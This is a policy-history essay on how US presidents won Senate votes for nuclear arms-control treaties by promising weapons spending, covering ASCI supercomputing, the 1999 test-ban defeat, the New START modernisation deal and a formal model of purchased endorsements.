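The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, or ASCI, was the part of stewardship with the widest effects outside weapons work. Livermore estimated that adequate simulations would need a computer capable of more than 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion calculations a second. That was more than 7,000 times the speed of Livermore's fastest machine, which ran at 13.7 billion. Reis gave the laboratories ten years because many of the scientists who had worked on underground tests would be retiring by about 2005, and the programme needed them to check the simulations before they left.

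Clinton requested $45 million for ASCI in fiscal 1996. The Republican Congress was cutting many other programmes, but it provided $85 million and for several years continued to give ASCI more than he asked for. The budget reached $747 million in 2001. Spending over the first decade exceeded $5.2 billion, roughly a tenth of stewardship spending. Some senators had doubts, however. According to ASCI's newsletter in 1995, the Senate Armed Services Committee appeared to believe that nuclear explosions, including very small ones, were the only near-term way to maintain the weapons.

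These are some of the machines that ASCI bought. The speeds come from Larzelere, Sandia Lab News (2024) and Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998).

| Computer | Builder | Laboratory | Year | Teraflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Intel and Sandia | Sandia | 1996 | 1 |
| Computer under an $85 million contract | IBM | Livermore | 1998 (ordered) | 10 |
| Purple | IBM | Livermore | 2005 | 100 |
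| BlueGene/L | IBM | Livermore | 2005 | 360 (peak) |

ASCI Red was the first computer to reach one teraflops. Purple met the original target on time with more than 12,000 commercial microprocessors. BlueGene/L used more than 131,000 slower, cheaper processors that needed less electricity.

The programme began at a bad time for supercomputer makers. The federal government, which had been their main customer, was buying fewer machines, and the computer industry was paying most of its attention to personal computers. Nine manufacturers presented ideas at an ASCI workshop in September 1994. By March 1995 nearly all of them had closed, were in financial trouble or earned most of their revenue from other products. Larzelere writes that keeping the supercomputer industry in business was a central, "if unstated", part of ASCI's mission.

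ASCI asked companies to develop machines that they could also sell to other customers, then paid for much larger versions. It committed early to parallel processing, in which many processors work on different parts of a problem at once. Many people then thought that such machines would be impossible to program or would break down constantly. ASCI also paid contractors to speed up work on the switches and software that connect the processors. It helped show that clusters of inexpensive computers running Linux, a free operating system, could do serious scientific work. It also funded unclassified simulations at five universities of problems such as rocket motors, turbine engines and exploding stars.

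IBM later called the programme "instrumental" in its recovery from near-collapse in the early 1990s. But IBM had reason to flatter an important customer, and Livermore commissioned Larzelere's history from him after he had helped to launch ASCI. Parallel computing had also been developing since the mid-1980s, and the personal-computer market was making microprocessors cheap independently of the weapons programme. ASCI was not the origin of the approach, but it probably brought large parallel machines into use several years earlier and kept more American companies in the business.

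The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, criticised the Energy Department in 1998 for buying major new supercomputers when it was not making full use of the ones it had. ASCI's managers replied that programmers needed such machines to learn how to use them. GAO published another report, *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999), less than four months before the Senate voted on the test ban.

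Better simulations also made it easier to consider new weapons. *The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative*, which Messina wrote while directing the programme, gave its goal as simulating new weapon designs as well as the ageing of old ones. In 2005 Thomas D'Agostino, then a senior official in the weapons programme, saw the government's ability to discuss a replacement warhead without testing it as proof of success. Supporters of a test ban had hoped it would stop countries from developing more advanced weapons. Stewardship weakened that effect for the United States, though designers remained reluctant to stray far from what they had tested.

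The computing programme is still running. A 25-year history by the Department of Energy (2022) has chapters on El Capitan, a later supercomputer at Livermore, and on machine learning and artificial intelligence. The government justified these computers as a way to maintain old warheads, but much of the technology was useful for almost any large calculation. This is relevant to an AI treaty that limits computing power.

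### Why the safeguards didn't win the vote

By 1999 the administration had the military's support, which had mattered so much in 1963. General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that the chiefs supported ratification "with the safeguards package". Senate Democrats then proposed writing the six safeguards into the resolution of ratification to bind later presidents. Jesse Helms, still chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and a leading opponent of the treaty, said, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards." The Senate adopted the safeguards by unanimous consent.

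On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 senators in favour, 51 against and one voting present. Approval needed 67 votes. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty, and no Democrat voted against it.

Part of the trouble was that the safeguards offered the laboratories an unfinished programme in exchange for giving up nuclear explosions altogether, which they had not been asked to do in 1963. ASCI was only four years into its ten-year plan. Opponents argued that testing was the only way to be sure that weapons would work, and that other countries could cheat without getting caught. A senator who believed this could vote to fund stewardship and against the treaty without contradiction.

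Opponents also risked very little by voting no. Congress had established stewardship in 1993, three years before the treaty opened for signature, and by the 1999 vote the United States had gone seven years without a test. Clinton could not credibly threaten to cancel the programme if the Senate rejected the treaty, because he would need it for as long as the moratorium lasted. Republicans who wanted strong laboratories therefore did not have to trade their votes for them, whereas in 1979 Sam Nunn had withheld his vote on SALT II until Carter promised a larger defence budget.

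Bower (2008), in *An Invitation to Struggle*, puts more weight on party politics. Several months before the vote, the Senate had acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial. Bower argues that many conservatives saw the treaty as another way to punish a president they despised, and that the two sides could probably have settled their differences if these had been purely technical. Helms refused to release the treaty from his committee until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, on missile defence and climate change. In the spring of 1999 Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, quietly began organising senators against it. Democrats demanding a vote didn't know how many he had already won over.

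Bower compares the test ban with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Clinton faced a Republican Senate then too. He had withdrawn the convention the previous September because he expected to lose. For the second attempt, he campaigned personally and made concessions to Helms and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, and the chemical industry lobbied on his side. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican known for his arms-control expertise, persuaded undecided colleagues. Lugar opposed the test ban, so the administration lacked an endorser whom other Republicans might have followed.

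The comparison suggests that a better campaign could have won more votes in 1999, though not necessarily the 19 more that the treaty needed. American law already required the destruction of the country's chemical weapons, and the armed forces had little use for them. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were still central to American defence, and the laboratories had relied on tests for almost 50 years. Impeachment had also made cooperation between Clinton and the Republicans harder than it had been in 1997.

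A larger package of safeguards would probably not have changed the result. Helms and his colleagues accepted what Clinton offered without complaining that it was too small, and the programme's main beneficiaries, the laboratories, had no votes. The safeguards helped Clinton keep the Joint Chiefs' support, but to win the Senate he also needed Republicans willing to trade their votes for concessions. Most of the treaty's opponents either did not believe that a substitute for testing would work or did not want to give him a victory.

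The Senate's version of the safeguards lapsed with the treaty, but the spending continued. In 2009 Barack Obama promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, objected that the country could ensure the safety of its stockpile only by testing or by "investing in a new generation of warheads". The Congressional Research Service suggested that year that a new package might also have to cover weapons factories, missiles, bombers and submarines. It warned that a package the treaty's supporters were comfortable with was unlikely to persuade its opponents, while one demanding enough to win the 67th senator might cost more than supporters thought the treaty was worth. Obama never brought the treaty to a vote.

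### The test ban in 2026

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996. The Russian newspaper article *Договор, не испытанный временем* (Kommersant, 2026) reported that a 179th country had recently ratified it. The treaty is still not in force because all 44 countries on a list of states with nuclear reactors must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

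The largest nuclear powers have instead relied on voluntary moratoriums since the 1990s. In late October 2025 Donald Trump put the American moratorium in doubt by ordering the Department of War, his name for the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department is responsible for testing nuclear weapons. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others missile tests, and later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

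Trump has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that the UN's disarmament chief warned in August 2026 that any new test could lead to others and to an arms race. The experts consulted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) also expected other countries to follow an American test, which would give them a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States already has more than 1,000 past tests and three decades of stewardship to draw on, so it could lose more than it gained from renewed testing.

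Under Safeguard F, a president who wanted to test would first have had to decide that the stockpile's reliability required it. Because the Senate rejected the treaty, Trump was free to base his order to test on what other countries were doing instead.

The United States is also still working on detecting secret tests, one of the oldest safeguards. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that runs the weapons programme, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts (NNSA 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the experiment imitated a method of hiding tests that China is alleged to use, in which a large underground space muffles the shock. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and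 China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was pressing Beijing to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites.

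## New START and the $85 billion nuclear modernisation plan

Barack Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, about 30 per cent below the limits then in force, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Case for the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. It also restored on-site inspections, which had stopped when the 1991 START treaty expired in December 2009.

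New START's demands were modest. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 111-6* noted that the treaty explicitly let both countries modernise their strategic weapons and barely restricted missile defence. According to Collina's *Key Senator May Oppose New Treaties*, the Pentagon planned to start its reductions with 100 empty missile silos and 47 bombers in storage, which it still had to count. Obama nevertheless had to accompany the treaty with a ten-year plan to spend more than $85 billion on nuclear warheads and the laboratories and factories that maintain them.

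### Nine Republican votes

Democrats and allied independents held 58 Senate seats in December 2010, so if every senator voted, Obama needed at least nine Republican votes. He also had little time, because Republicans had gained seats in the November elections and from January he would have needed 14.

In a 2009 speech in Prague, Obama had called for a world without nuclear weapons. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, complained in a speech (Congressional Record, 2010) that the Pentagon's latest review of nuclear policy mentioned this goal 30 times. The Senate had approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia without an opposing vote, but many Republicans wanted proof that Obama would maintain the weapons he kept.

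Jon Kyl, who had organised senators against the test ban in 1999, was by then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate and negotiated for his party. Congress had linked the treaty to modernisation before the two presidents signed it. Section 1251 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2010 required Obama to submit a plan for modernising the arsenal by the time he submitted the treaty, as the Heritage Foundation's *START Follow-On Treaty* explains.

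Obama sent Congress this plan, known as the 1251 report, on 13 May. It proposed $80 billion over ten years for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and "well over $100 billion" for missiles, submarines and bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Kyl argued that the NNSA needed more. General Kevin Chilton, the commander of the nuclear forces, and James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, flew to Phoenix to see him during the November recess. In Kyl's account, printed in the Congressional Record (2012), they told him, "You were right. We were wrong," and promised more than $4 billion extra over five years.

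The administration published the increase on 17 November. But according to the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think-tank, Kyl said that month that there was not enough time to deal with the treaty before the new Congress. A delay would have left Obama needing five more Republican votes.

### How much of the money was new

The NNSA's weapons budget was $6.4 billion in fiscal 2010, so ten years at that level would have cost $64 billion. The rest of this breakdown is derived from the yearly projections reprinted in the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010).

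| Part of the NNSA plan, fiscal 2011–20 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten years at the 2010 level | $64 billion |
| Increases in the May plan | About $16 billion |
| Increases added in November | Over $5 billion |
| Total | Over $85 billion |

Inflation accounts for part of the $21 billion increase. At 2 per cent a year, it would alone have raised the ten-year cost to about $71 billion, leaving roughly $14 billion of real growth. Some of that growth made up for earlier cuts. Officials reported in the *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010) that the weapons budget had lost about a fifth of its purchasing power between fiscal 2005 and 2010.

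In February 2010, two months before the signing, Obama requested an increase of nearly 10 per cent in the NNSA's weapons budget, the first of the increases in the May plan. Linton Brooks, a former head of the agency, said he would "have killed for that budget" (quoted in Reif 2010, *New START and Nuclear Modernization*). Obama may have intended the increase partly to prepare the Senate for the treaty, since section 1251 was already law, but his administration also wanted to repair the weapons complex.

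The November addition is easier to connect to the treaty. It provided $4.1 billion for fiscal 2012–16 and smaller increases in later years. Officials explained it as a response to better information about costs, and some of it clearly was. About a quarter of the $4.1 billion was for contractors' pensions. Another $400 million was for a new arming and fuzing system for the W88, a submarine warhead, and $340 million was for two large buildings:

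- The Chemistry and Metallurgy Research Replacement (CMRR) was to be a plutonium facility at Los Alamos, New Mexico.
- The Uranium Processing Facility (UPF) was to replace old buildings at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

The May estimates relied on designs that were about 10 per cent complete. By November the designs were about 45 per cent complete, and officials thought the two buildings could together cost as much as $12.3 billion. The existing buildings were in poor condition. Kyl told the Senate that Los Alamos had to put a new roof on a building it expected to abandon in 10 or 12 years (Congressional Record, 2010).

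Some Democrats thought Kyl was asking for too much. Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, who chaired the subcommittee that funded nuclear weapons, heard about the extra $4 billion on his car radio. He pointed out that the government was borrowing 40 cents of every dollar it spent and saw no sense in providing large sums for buildings that engineers had not finished designing.

Much less of the $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers was new. Chilton told a senator that it covered upkeep of existing forces and initial work on a new submarine, but not a new bomber, ICBM or cruise missile. The submarine accounted for $29.4 billion, and the Navy had begun funding research on it in fiscal 2010. For the other three, the Pentagon had only preliminary figures, such as $26 million a year to assess what a new ICBM would need to do.

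### How Republicans tried to hold Obama to the plan

The plan ran until 2020, three years after a second Obama term would end, and Congress would have to pass a new law each year to fund it. Republicans therefore wanted more than a budget projection. In September, Congress had offered some reassurance by giving the NNSA its full 10 per cent increase in a temporary spending law that held most other programmes at the previous year's level.

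On 16 December four senior members of the Senate Appropriations Committee, two from each party, wrote to Obama supporting both the treaty and full funding for the plan. They asked him to include the money in his future budgets and to exempt it from any limits on non-defence spending. The exemption mattered because the NNSA is part of the Energy Department. Obama replied on 20 December that his administration would pursue the programmes "for as long as I am President" and would treat the money "on the same basis as defense spending".

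Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican and one of the four, read the letters into the record the next day. He said he would vote for the treaty because it left the country with enough warheads "to blow any attacker to kingdom come" and because of the $85 billion plan to make sure they worked.

The Senate also wrote the plan into its resolution of ratification. Three conditions in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) dealt with modernisation:

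- Condition 9 stated the Senate's view that the country was committed to funding at least the levels in the ten-year plan. If Congress appropriated less, the president had 60 days to report how he would fix the shortfall and whether the United States should stay in the treaty.
- Condition 11 required the president to certify that he intended to modernise or replace all three parts of the nuclear force, which are bombers, land-based missiles and submarines.
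- Condition 13 required him to certify that he intended to speed up the design of the two new buildings "to the extent possible" and then request full funding for them.

Condition 13 came from Kyl. His draft required Obama to accelerate the designs, and the final version added the words "to the extent possible". The conditions required Obama to state his intentions and explain any shortfall, but none obliged him to obtain a particular sum.

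### Kyl's no and Corker's yes

The Senate accepted Kyl's condition on 22 December and approved the treaty later that day by 71 votes to 26. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, but Kyl did not. Leone (2021) reports in *Arms Control, Modernization Consensus Gone, Modernization Architect Says* that Kyl objected to the treaty's terms.

Kyl had argued on the Senate floor that the weapons complex needed modernising whether or not senators approved the treaty. He could quote Thomas D'Agostino, the head of the NNSA, who had said that the agency's plans were essential "irrespective" of ratification. As with stockpile stewardship in 1999, the administration could hardly threaten to withdraw the money, so Kyl could accept it and still oppose the treaty.

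Brent Scowcroft, a national security adviser to two Republican presidents, and Jake Garn, a former Republican senator, supported the treaty and thought that this underestimated the risk of voting no. They argued that New START had persuaded Democrats who disliked nuclear weapons to pay for modernising them, and Republicans who disliked arms control to vote for a treaty. If Republicans rejected the treaty, they warned, the Democrats might stop supporting the spending.

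Bob Corker, Tennessee's other Republican senator, recommended the treaty to colleagues who were still undecided. He sat on the Foreign Relations Committee and had worked on the treaty for months. Shortly before the vote he told them that there was "no way in the world" they would have got these modernisation commitments without the treaty, and that with so many accommodations they should "say yes to yes". He joked that New START could be called the Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010. Corker and Alexander also had a local interest in the plan, because one of its two most expensive buildings would be built in Tennessee.

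Besides the money, Obama offered a written promise on 18 December to continue developing missile defences. The Senate later adopted an amendment from Corker and others requiring him to tell Russia so. John Kerry, who managed the treaty on the floor, accepted the amendment as a description of what Obama was already doing.

With 97 senators voting, the treaty would have failed if seven supporters had changed sides. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, later said that the modernisation plan had played "a fairly significant role" in the Senate's willingness to approve the treaty. In 2012, Alexander doubted that it would have passed without the promised funding, according to Heritage Action's *New START's "quid pro quo" Stops* (2012).

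### Whether Obama kept his promise

In January 2011 Kyl said in the Senate that Congress had to hold Obama to his word. He expected $7.6 billion for the NNSA in the next budget, both new buildings by 2020 and significant money for a new submarine and bomber, according to the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2011). Obama signed the required certifications on 2 February, and the treaty took effect three days later. His budget request for fiscal 2012 matched the plan, but his next two requests did not.

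| Fiscal year | NNSA weapons budget in the 2010 plan | Obama's request |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $7.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 2013 | $7.9 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 2014 | $8.4 billion | About $7.9 billion |

Congress made the first cuts to the plan. Six days after the treaty took effect, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee introduced a bill giving the NNSA $312.4 million less than Obama had requested for fiscal 2011 (Reif, 2013, *Fact Sheet*). House Republicans then proposed cutting almost $600 million from the fiscal 2012 request. Congress restored some of the money both times, but the 2012 budget fell $416 million short of the plan.

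In August 2011 both parties agreed to the Budget Control Act, which capped federal spending and cut planned growth in defence spending by $487 billion over ten years. The following February, Obama requested $372 million less for the NNSA in fiscal 2013 than the plan had projected. He requested no money for the plutonium building and postponed it for at least five years.

Kyl said Obama had broken his commitment to the Senate. He calculated that the new budget would leave the NNSA $4.3 billion short over five years, slightly more than the increase he had been promised in November 2010. He also complained of two-year delays to work on two types of warhead. Corker said in June that he was "highly disappointed" and would be reluctant to approve any treaty from Obama until the funding changed. He faced a primary election in August, which may have encouraged him to say so publicly.

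The Arms Control Association, which had supported the treaty, defended Obama in *Reality Check* (2012). It calculated that NNSA weapons funding had risen by 13 per cent since 2009, and that the disputed request would add another 5 per cent while other agencies were shrinking. It thought the NNSA could not afford to build both new buildings at once, which might cost $6 billion or more each, and that existing laboratories could handle the plutonium work in the meantime. D'Agostino testified that the request fully met the needs of the stockpile.

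Obama's defenders compared the NNSA's budget with what it had received before, and by that measure it had grown considerably. Kyl compared it with the 2010 plan, and Obama did request less than that plan projected. But officials had written in November 2010 that such projections were not "fixed in stone", and neither side had foreseen the budget caps. Kyl had the better case on the plutonium building, because Obama had certified that he would speed up its design and then postponed the building a year later. The words "to the extent possible" gave Obama a legal defence, but senators who had voted for the treaty because of that promise could still feel misled.

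The 2012 shortfall triggered the report required by condition 9, which the energy and defence secretaries submitted in June 2012. The report explained the shortfall but stated that "no additional resources are requested", so the condition had not produced any more money.

Republicans also tried to use the treaty as leverage. Kyl introduced a bill on its implementation in May 2011, according to the Congressional Record's *New START Implementation Act* (2011). In 2012 House Republicans proposed denying funds for the treaty's reductions until Obama certified that modernisation was following the plan. The White House threatened a veto, and the Senate Armed Services Committee did not adopt the proposal. Corker did not support it either, so the main penalty he could impose was to withhold his vote from the next treaty.

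### Modernisation after the treaty

The United States and Russia extended New START in February 2021, days before it would have expired. Russia suspended implementation in February 2023. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a think-tank critical of the treaty, then reprinted testimony from 2010 and argued that events had proved the treaty's opponents right. The treaty expired in February 2026, but the modernisation spending continued. Total US defence spending was rising by more than 17 per cent (Arms Control Association, 2026).

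Every two years the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what current plans for nuclear forces will cost over the next decade. The latest estimate, from CBO (2025), is $946 billion for 2025–34, or about $95 billion a year. Of this, $357 billion is for operating the forces, $309 billion for modernising missiles, submarines, bombers and their warheads, and $72 billion for modernising the weapons laboratories and factories. Most of the remainder is an allowance of $129 billion for costs exceeding the budget.

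The earlier totals below come from CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* and *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032*, each of which also gives the change from the previous estimate.

| Ten-year period | CBO estimate |
|---|---|
| 2017–26 | $400 billion |
| 2019–28 | $494 billion |
| 2021–30 | $634 billion |
| 2023–32 | $756 billion |
| 2025–34 | $946 billion |

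These figures exaggerate the growth in costs because they include inflation and because each new period contains more years of expensive production. They also cover more than the 2010 plan did, including command systems and possible cost overruns.

Even so, the latest total excludes a large overrun on Sentinel, the ICBM due to replace Minuteman III. Landay reported for Reuters that Sentinel's cost had risen by 81 per cent. An increase of that size triggers a review under the Nunn-McCurdy law, and during the review the Pentagon revoked the programme's approval for full development. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) reports that the Pentagon expected to make a new decision by the end of 2026 and deploy the missile in the early 2030s.

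Much of the work is construction. The Air Force has to replace more than 600 facilities in five states, and software problems have added to the delays (Scanlon, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*). In October 2026 it was considering buying land for 120 new silos, according to *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026). The Air Force still had no new cost estimate that autumn, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

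### How much of the spending came from the bargain

The money that Obama added to win votes for New START was a small part of the nuclear spending that followed. The clearest addition is the $4.1 billion of November 2010. All the increases over the 2010 budget total about $21 billion over ten years, some of which Congress never provided. That averages about $2 billion a year, compared with the $95 billion a year that the CBO now expects nuclear forces to cost.

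The arsenal's age explains much more. The United States had spent decades extending the life of old weapons instead of building new ones, so many were due for replacement at about the same time. In 2010 the Navy expected to start retiring its Trident submarines in fiscal 2027, and the Air Force planned to keep Minuteman III and its nuclear cruise missile only until about 2030. Some of the warhead factories dated from the Second World War. Any president would have faced these deadlines, even without New START.

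The bargain may have had more influence on which weapons the country replaced. Condition 11 committed a president who wanted fewer nuclear weapons to keeping all three parts of the force. The Arms Control Association's *Modernizing the Triad on a Tight Budget* noted that the 2010 plan would support essentially the same force structure for at least 60 years, four times as long as the treaty lasted. A Democratic president who had not needed Republican votes could have considered giving up the land-based missiles, which would have made Sentinel unnecessary.

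But the condition allowed Obama to modernise old missiles instead of buying new ones, and it set no numbers or dates. Later presidents chose to continue the modernisation. In 2021 Kyl said that the 2010 agreement no longer existed, though Congress had sharply increased the NNSA's budget under Trump. That year Adam Smith, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, wanted to look seriously at keeping Minuteman III for longer. He expected most House Democrats to vote against the idea, although Obama, who had made the promise, had left office four years earlier.

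## What decided the price and whether it bought the votes

The five compensation deals varied in who set the terms, how far the government kept its promises and whether the Senate approved the treaty.

| Agreement | Who set the terms | Promised | Delivered | Senate vote | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Joint Chiefs, with pressure from Jackson and Stennis's subcommittee | Underground tests, strong laboratories, readiness for atmospheric tests, better detection | Tests and laboratories; readiness until the mid-1970s | 80–19 | The treaty, and safeguards that later presidents rewrote |
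| SALT I, 1972 | Joint Chiefs and Laird | Trident, the B-1, a cruise missile, a defence site at Washington | Trident late, the B-1 after a cancellation, no Washington site | 88–2 | Trident and the cruise missile |
| SALT II, 1979 | Joint Chiefs and Nunn | The MX missile and budget growth of over 4.5 per cent a year | 50 MX missiles instead of 200; a larger budget | None | The MX and the higher budget |
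| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Joint Chiefs and laboratory directors | Stockpile stewardship and five other safeguards | $68.9 billion for all weapons work, fiscal 1996–2008 | 48–51 | Stewardship and its supercomputers |
| New START, 2010 | Kyl and other Republicans | $85 billion over ten years for warheads, laboratories and factories | The first request in full, then less than planned | 71–26 | Modernisation of the whole nuclear force |

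Larger promises did not reliably win more votes. Clinton offered a research programme that is still running, and his treaty fell 19 votes short. Nixon added $168 million to a budget of nearly $82 billion, and the ABM Treaty passed with 28 votes to spare.

Nixon hardly needed to promise military spending to win over senators. According to Kreps and colleagues, his administration was hearing in January 1972, months before the Joint Chiefs stated their condition, that no more than 20 senators would oppose an agreement, well short of the 34 needed to defeat a treaty. The promises probably mattered more for keeping the Joint Chiefs from testifying against SALT I, which could have led more senators to oppose it.

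The two SALT agreements allow a rough comparison of price. Laird's request came to about 0.2 per cent of one year's defence budget. Carter's promise to raise annual growth from 3 to 4.5 per cent was worth about $34 billion over five years, or roughly 4 per cent of what the Pentagon would have received in that time. The first figure leaves out Trident and the B-1, which Nixon had already planned, and the second includes growth that Carter might have approved anyway. Still, Carter seems to have paid far more than Nixon, and his treaty never reached a vote.

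Presidents gave up less when they already wanted what the other side was asking for, as Nixon did with Trident. Whether a promise could win votes also depended on what senators expected to happen if they voted no. In 1999 they could reject the test ban and still keep the stockpile stewardship programme. In 2010 Kyl and Corker considered the same package but disagreed about whether the modernisation money depended on the treaty. Kyl voted against the treaty and Corker voted for it.

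### How a purchased endorsement can still inform senators

Kreps and colleagues explain the difference between Nixon's price and Carter's by what senators know. Their formal model has three American players: a president, an endorser and a pivotal senator. Each judges military effort by the same formula:

U = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

In this formula, m is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military, and f is the share its rival spends. The first term, 1 − m, is what remains for everything else. The American share of a contested international good is m/(m + f), which grows as m rises relative to f. The weight g measures how much a person values that good, so a hawk has a higher g than a dove. In the paper's supplement, Kreps and colleagues show that each person's ideal m is √(g × f) − f, which rises with g.

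A treaty is safe if the rival will keep it and unsafe if the rival will cheat. The president and the endorser know which kind it is, but the pivotal senator has to guess. A fairly hawkish president would sign only a safe treaty, so the signature is enough to reassure the senator. A very dovish president wants to reduce military effort even if the rival does not, and would sign either kind, so the senator learns nothing from the signature and looks to the endorser.

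An endorser who is more hawkish than the pivotal senator will refuse to support some treaties that the senator would approve if sure they were safe. Without payments, a dovish president can then either sign a modest treaty that the endorser will support or sign a more ambitious one without an endorsement and risk defeat. The Senate has to reject some of these ambitious treaties, including good ones, because if it approved them all, dovish presidents would start submitting unsafe treaties too.

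A payment gives the president a third option, which is to compensate the endorser for cuts that go further than the endorser wants. Senators can still learn from an endorsement they know the president has bought, because the endorser knows whether the treaty is safe, loses more from an unsafe one, and so demands a larger payment to support it. The pivotal senator can infer from a modest payment that the rival is likely to comply, and from a very large one that it may not.

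This also explains why a president would bargain with the endorser and not directly with the pivotal senator. The senator cannot tell a safe treaty from an unsafe one, so a president with a safe treaty would have to offer more than a president with an unsafe one would be willing to. The endorser can tell the difference and will accept less.

Kreps and colleagues don't specify what form the concession takes, but they expect it to be defence spending. An endorser has to argue that the whole package is safe for the country, and a favour on an unrelated subject would undermine that argument.

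### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real treaty. The United States and its rival each start by devoting 0.4 of their resources to the military. A dovish president signs a treaty under which the rival will cut to 0.3 and the United States to 0.2. The endorser has a g of 2.5 and the pivotal senator a g of 1.9. Putting these values into the formula gives:

| Outcome | US effort | Rival's effort | Endorser's U | Pivotal senator's U |
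|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.850 | 1.550 |
| Treaty, rival complies | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.800 | 1.560 |
| Treaty, rival cheats | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.633 | 1.433 |
| Treaty plus permitted spending, rival complies | 0.227 | 0.3 | 1.850 | 1.591 |

The pivotal senator gains a little from the treaty if the rival complies and loses much more if the rival cheats. With no other information, this senator would need to be about 92 per cent sure that the rival would comply before voting yes.

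The endorser opposes even a safe treaty, because it is worth 1.800 to him or her and having no treaty is worth 1.850. To win the endorser's support for a safe treaty, the president has to return roughly 0.027 as spending on permitted programmes, which raises American effort to about 0.227. If the rival is going to cheat and stay at 0.4, the endorser will accept the treaty only if American effort also returns to 0.4. The president then has to give back 0.2, more than seven times as much, which cancels the American cut. A senator who sees the endorser settle for 0.027 can conclude that the endorser expects the rival to comply.

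Partisanship raises the price. Suppose the endorser belongs to the other party and would gain 0.05, in the same units, from seeing the president defeated. The president must then return about 0.059 in spending instead of 0.027. If the gain is about 0.18, the president has to give back the whole cut even though the rival is honest. Kreps and colleagues note that an outsider cannot distinguish a partisan endorser from a more hawkish one, because both behave the same way. They expect growing polarisation to make treaties more expensive for Democratic presidents and to encourage them to use executive agreements, which avoid the two-thirds vote.

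The package leaves total American effort at 0.227, the same as under a shallower treaty. The president gets a tighter limit on the weapons the treaty covers in exchange for giving the endorser more of the weapons it doesn't cover. This exchange may still be worthwhile if the limited weapons are especially dangerous, or if the rival would have refused a shallower treaty. But a rival that cared about total American effort should also object to the extra spending. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this possibility, and note that Moscow does not seem to have objected to Carter's or Obama's increases.

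### Nixon and Carter, Bush and Obama

Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms-control agreements with Moscow since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and the Senate approved them all, with no more than six votes against any of them. Democratic presidents signed six, and the Senate approved four, three of them with 15 or more votes against. With so few agreements, the difference in approval rates is not statistically significant. The model also predicts that doves will often succeed, but at a higher price, so the price each president paid is a better test than the approval rate.

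The comparison of SALT I with SALT II fits the model. Nixon worked hard to win over hawks, mostly by reassuring them. On 20 May 1972 he asked Alexander Haig to approach conservative senators and opinion makers individually and tell them that "the military totally supports what we are doing". The Joint Chiefs did not give even conditional consent until five days later. Nixon evidently thought their support was his best argument, since he claimed it before they had given it. Haig expected trouble from the Republican right but thought that its members "have nowhere else to go".

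Nixon's other concessions to hawks cost little money. He backed Henry Jackson's amendment calling for equal numbers in the next treaty. After the votes, he also carried out what Kreps and colleagues call a "purge" of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which they say suited his own inclinations.

Carter could not count on the hawks in his own party, and he had to offer a missile and a budget increase that he disliked. But any president might have had to concede more for SALT II than for SALT I, because it limited more kinds of weapons and many senators had lost faith in détente by 1979. Kreps and colleagues reply that Carter inherited a nearly complete agreement from Gerald Ford, so a second treaty was possible for a Republican. But Ford never had to get his version through the Senate.

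George W. Bush and Barack Obama make a closer comparison because their treaties were more alike. Bush's Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty, took about five months to negotiate in 2002. It required each country to reduce its operationally deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within a decade. It did not require either country to destroy warheads, and it relied on inspections under the 1991 START treaty to check compliance.

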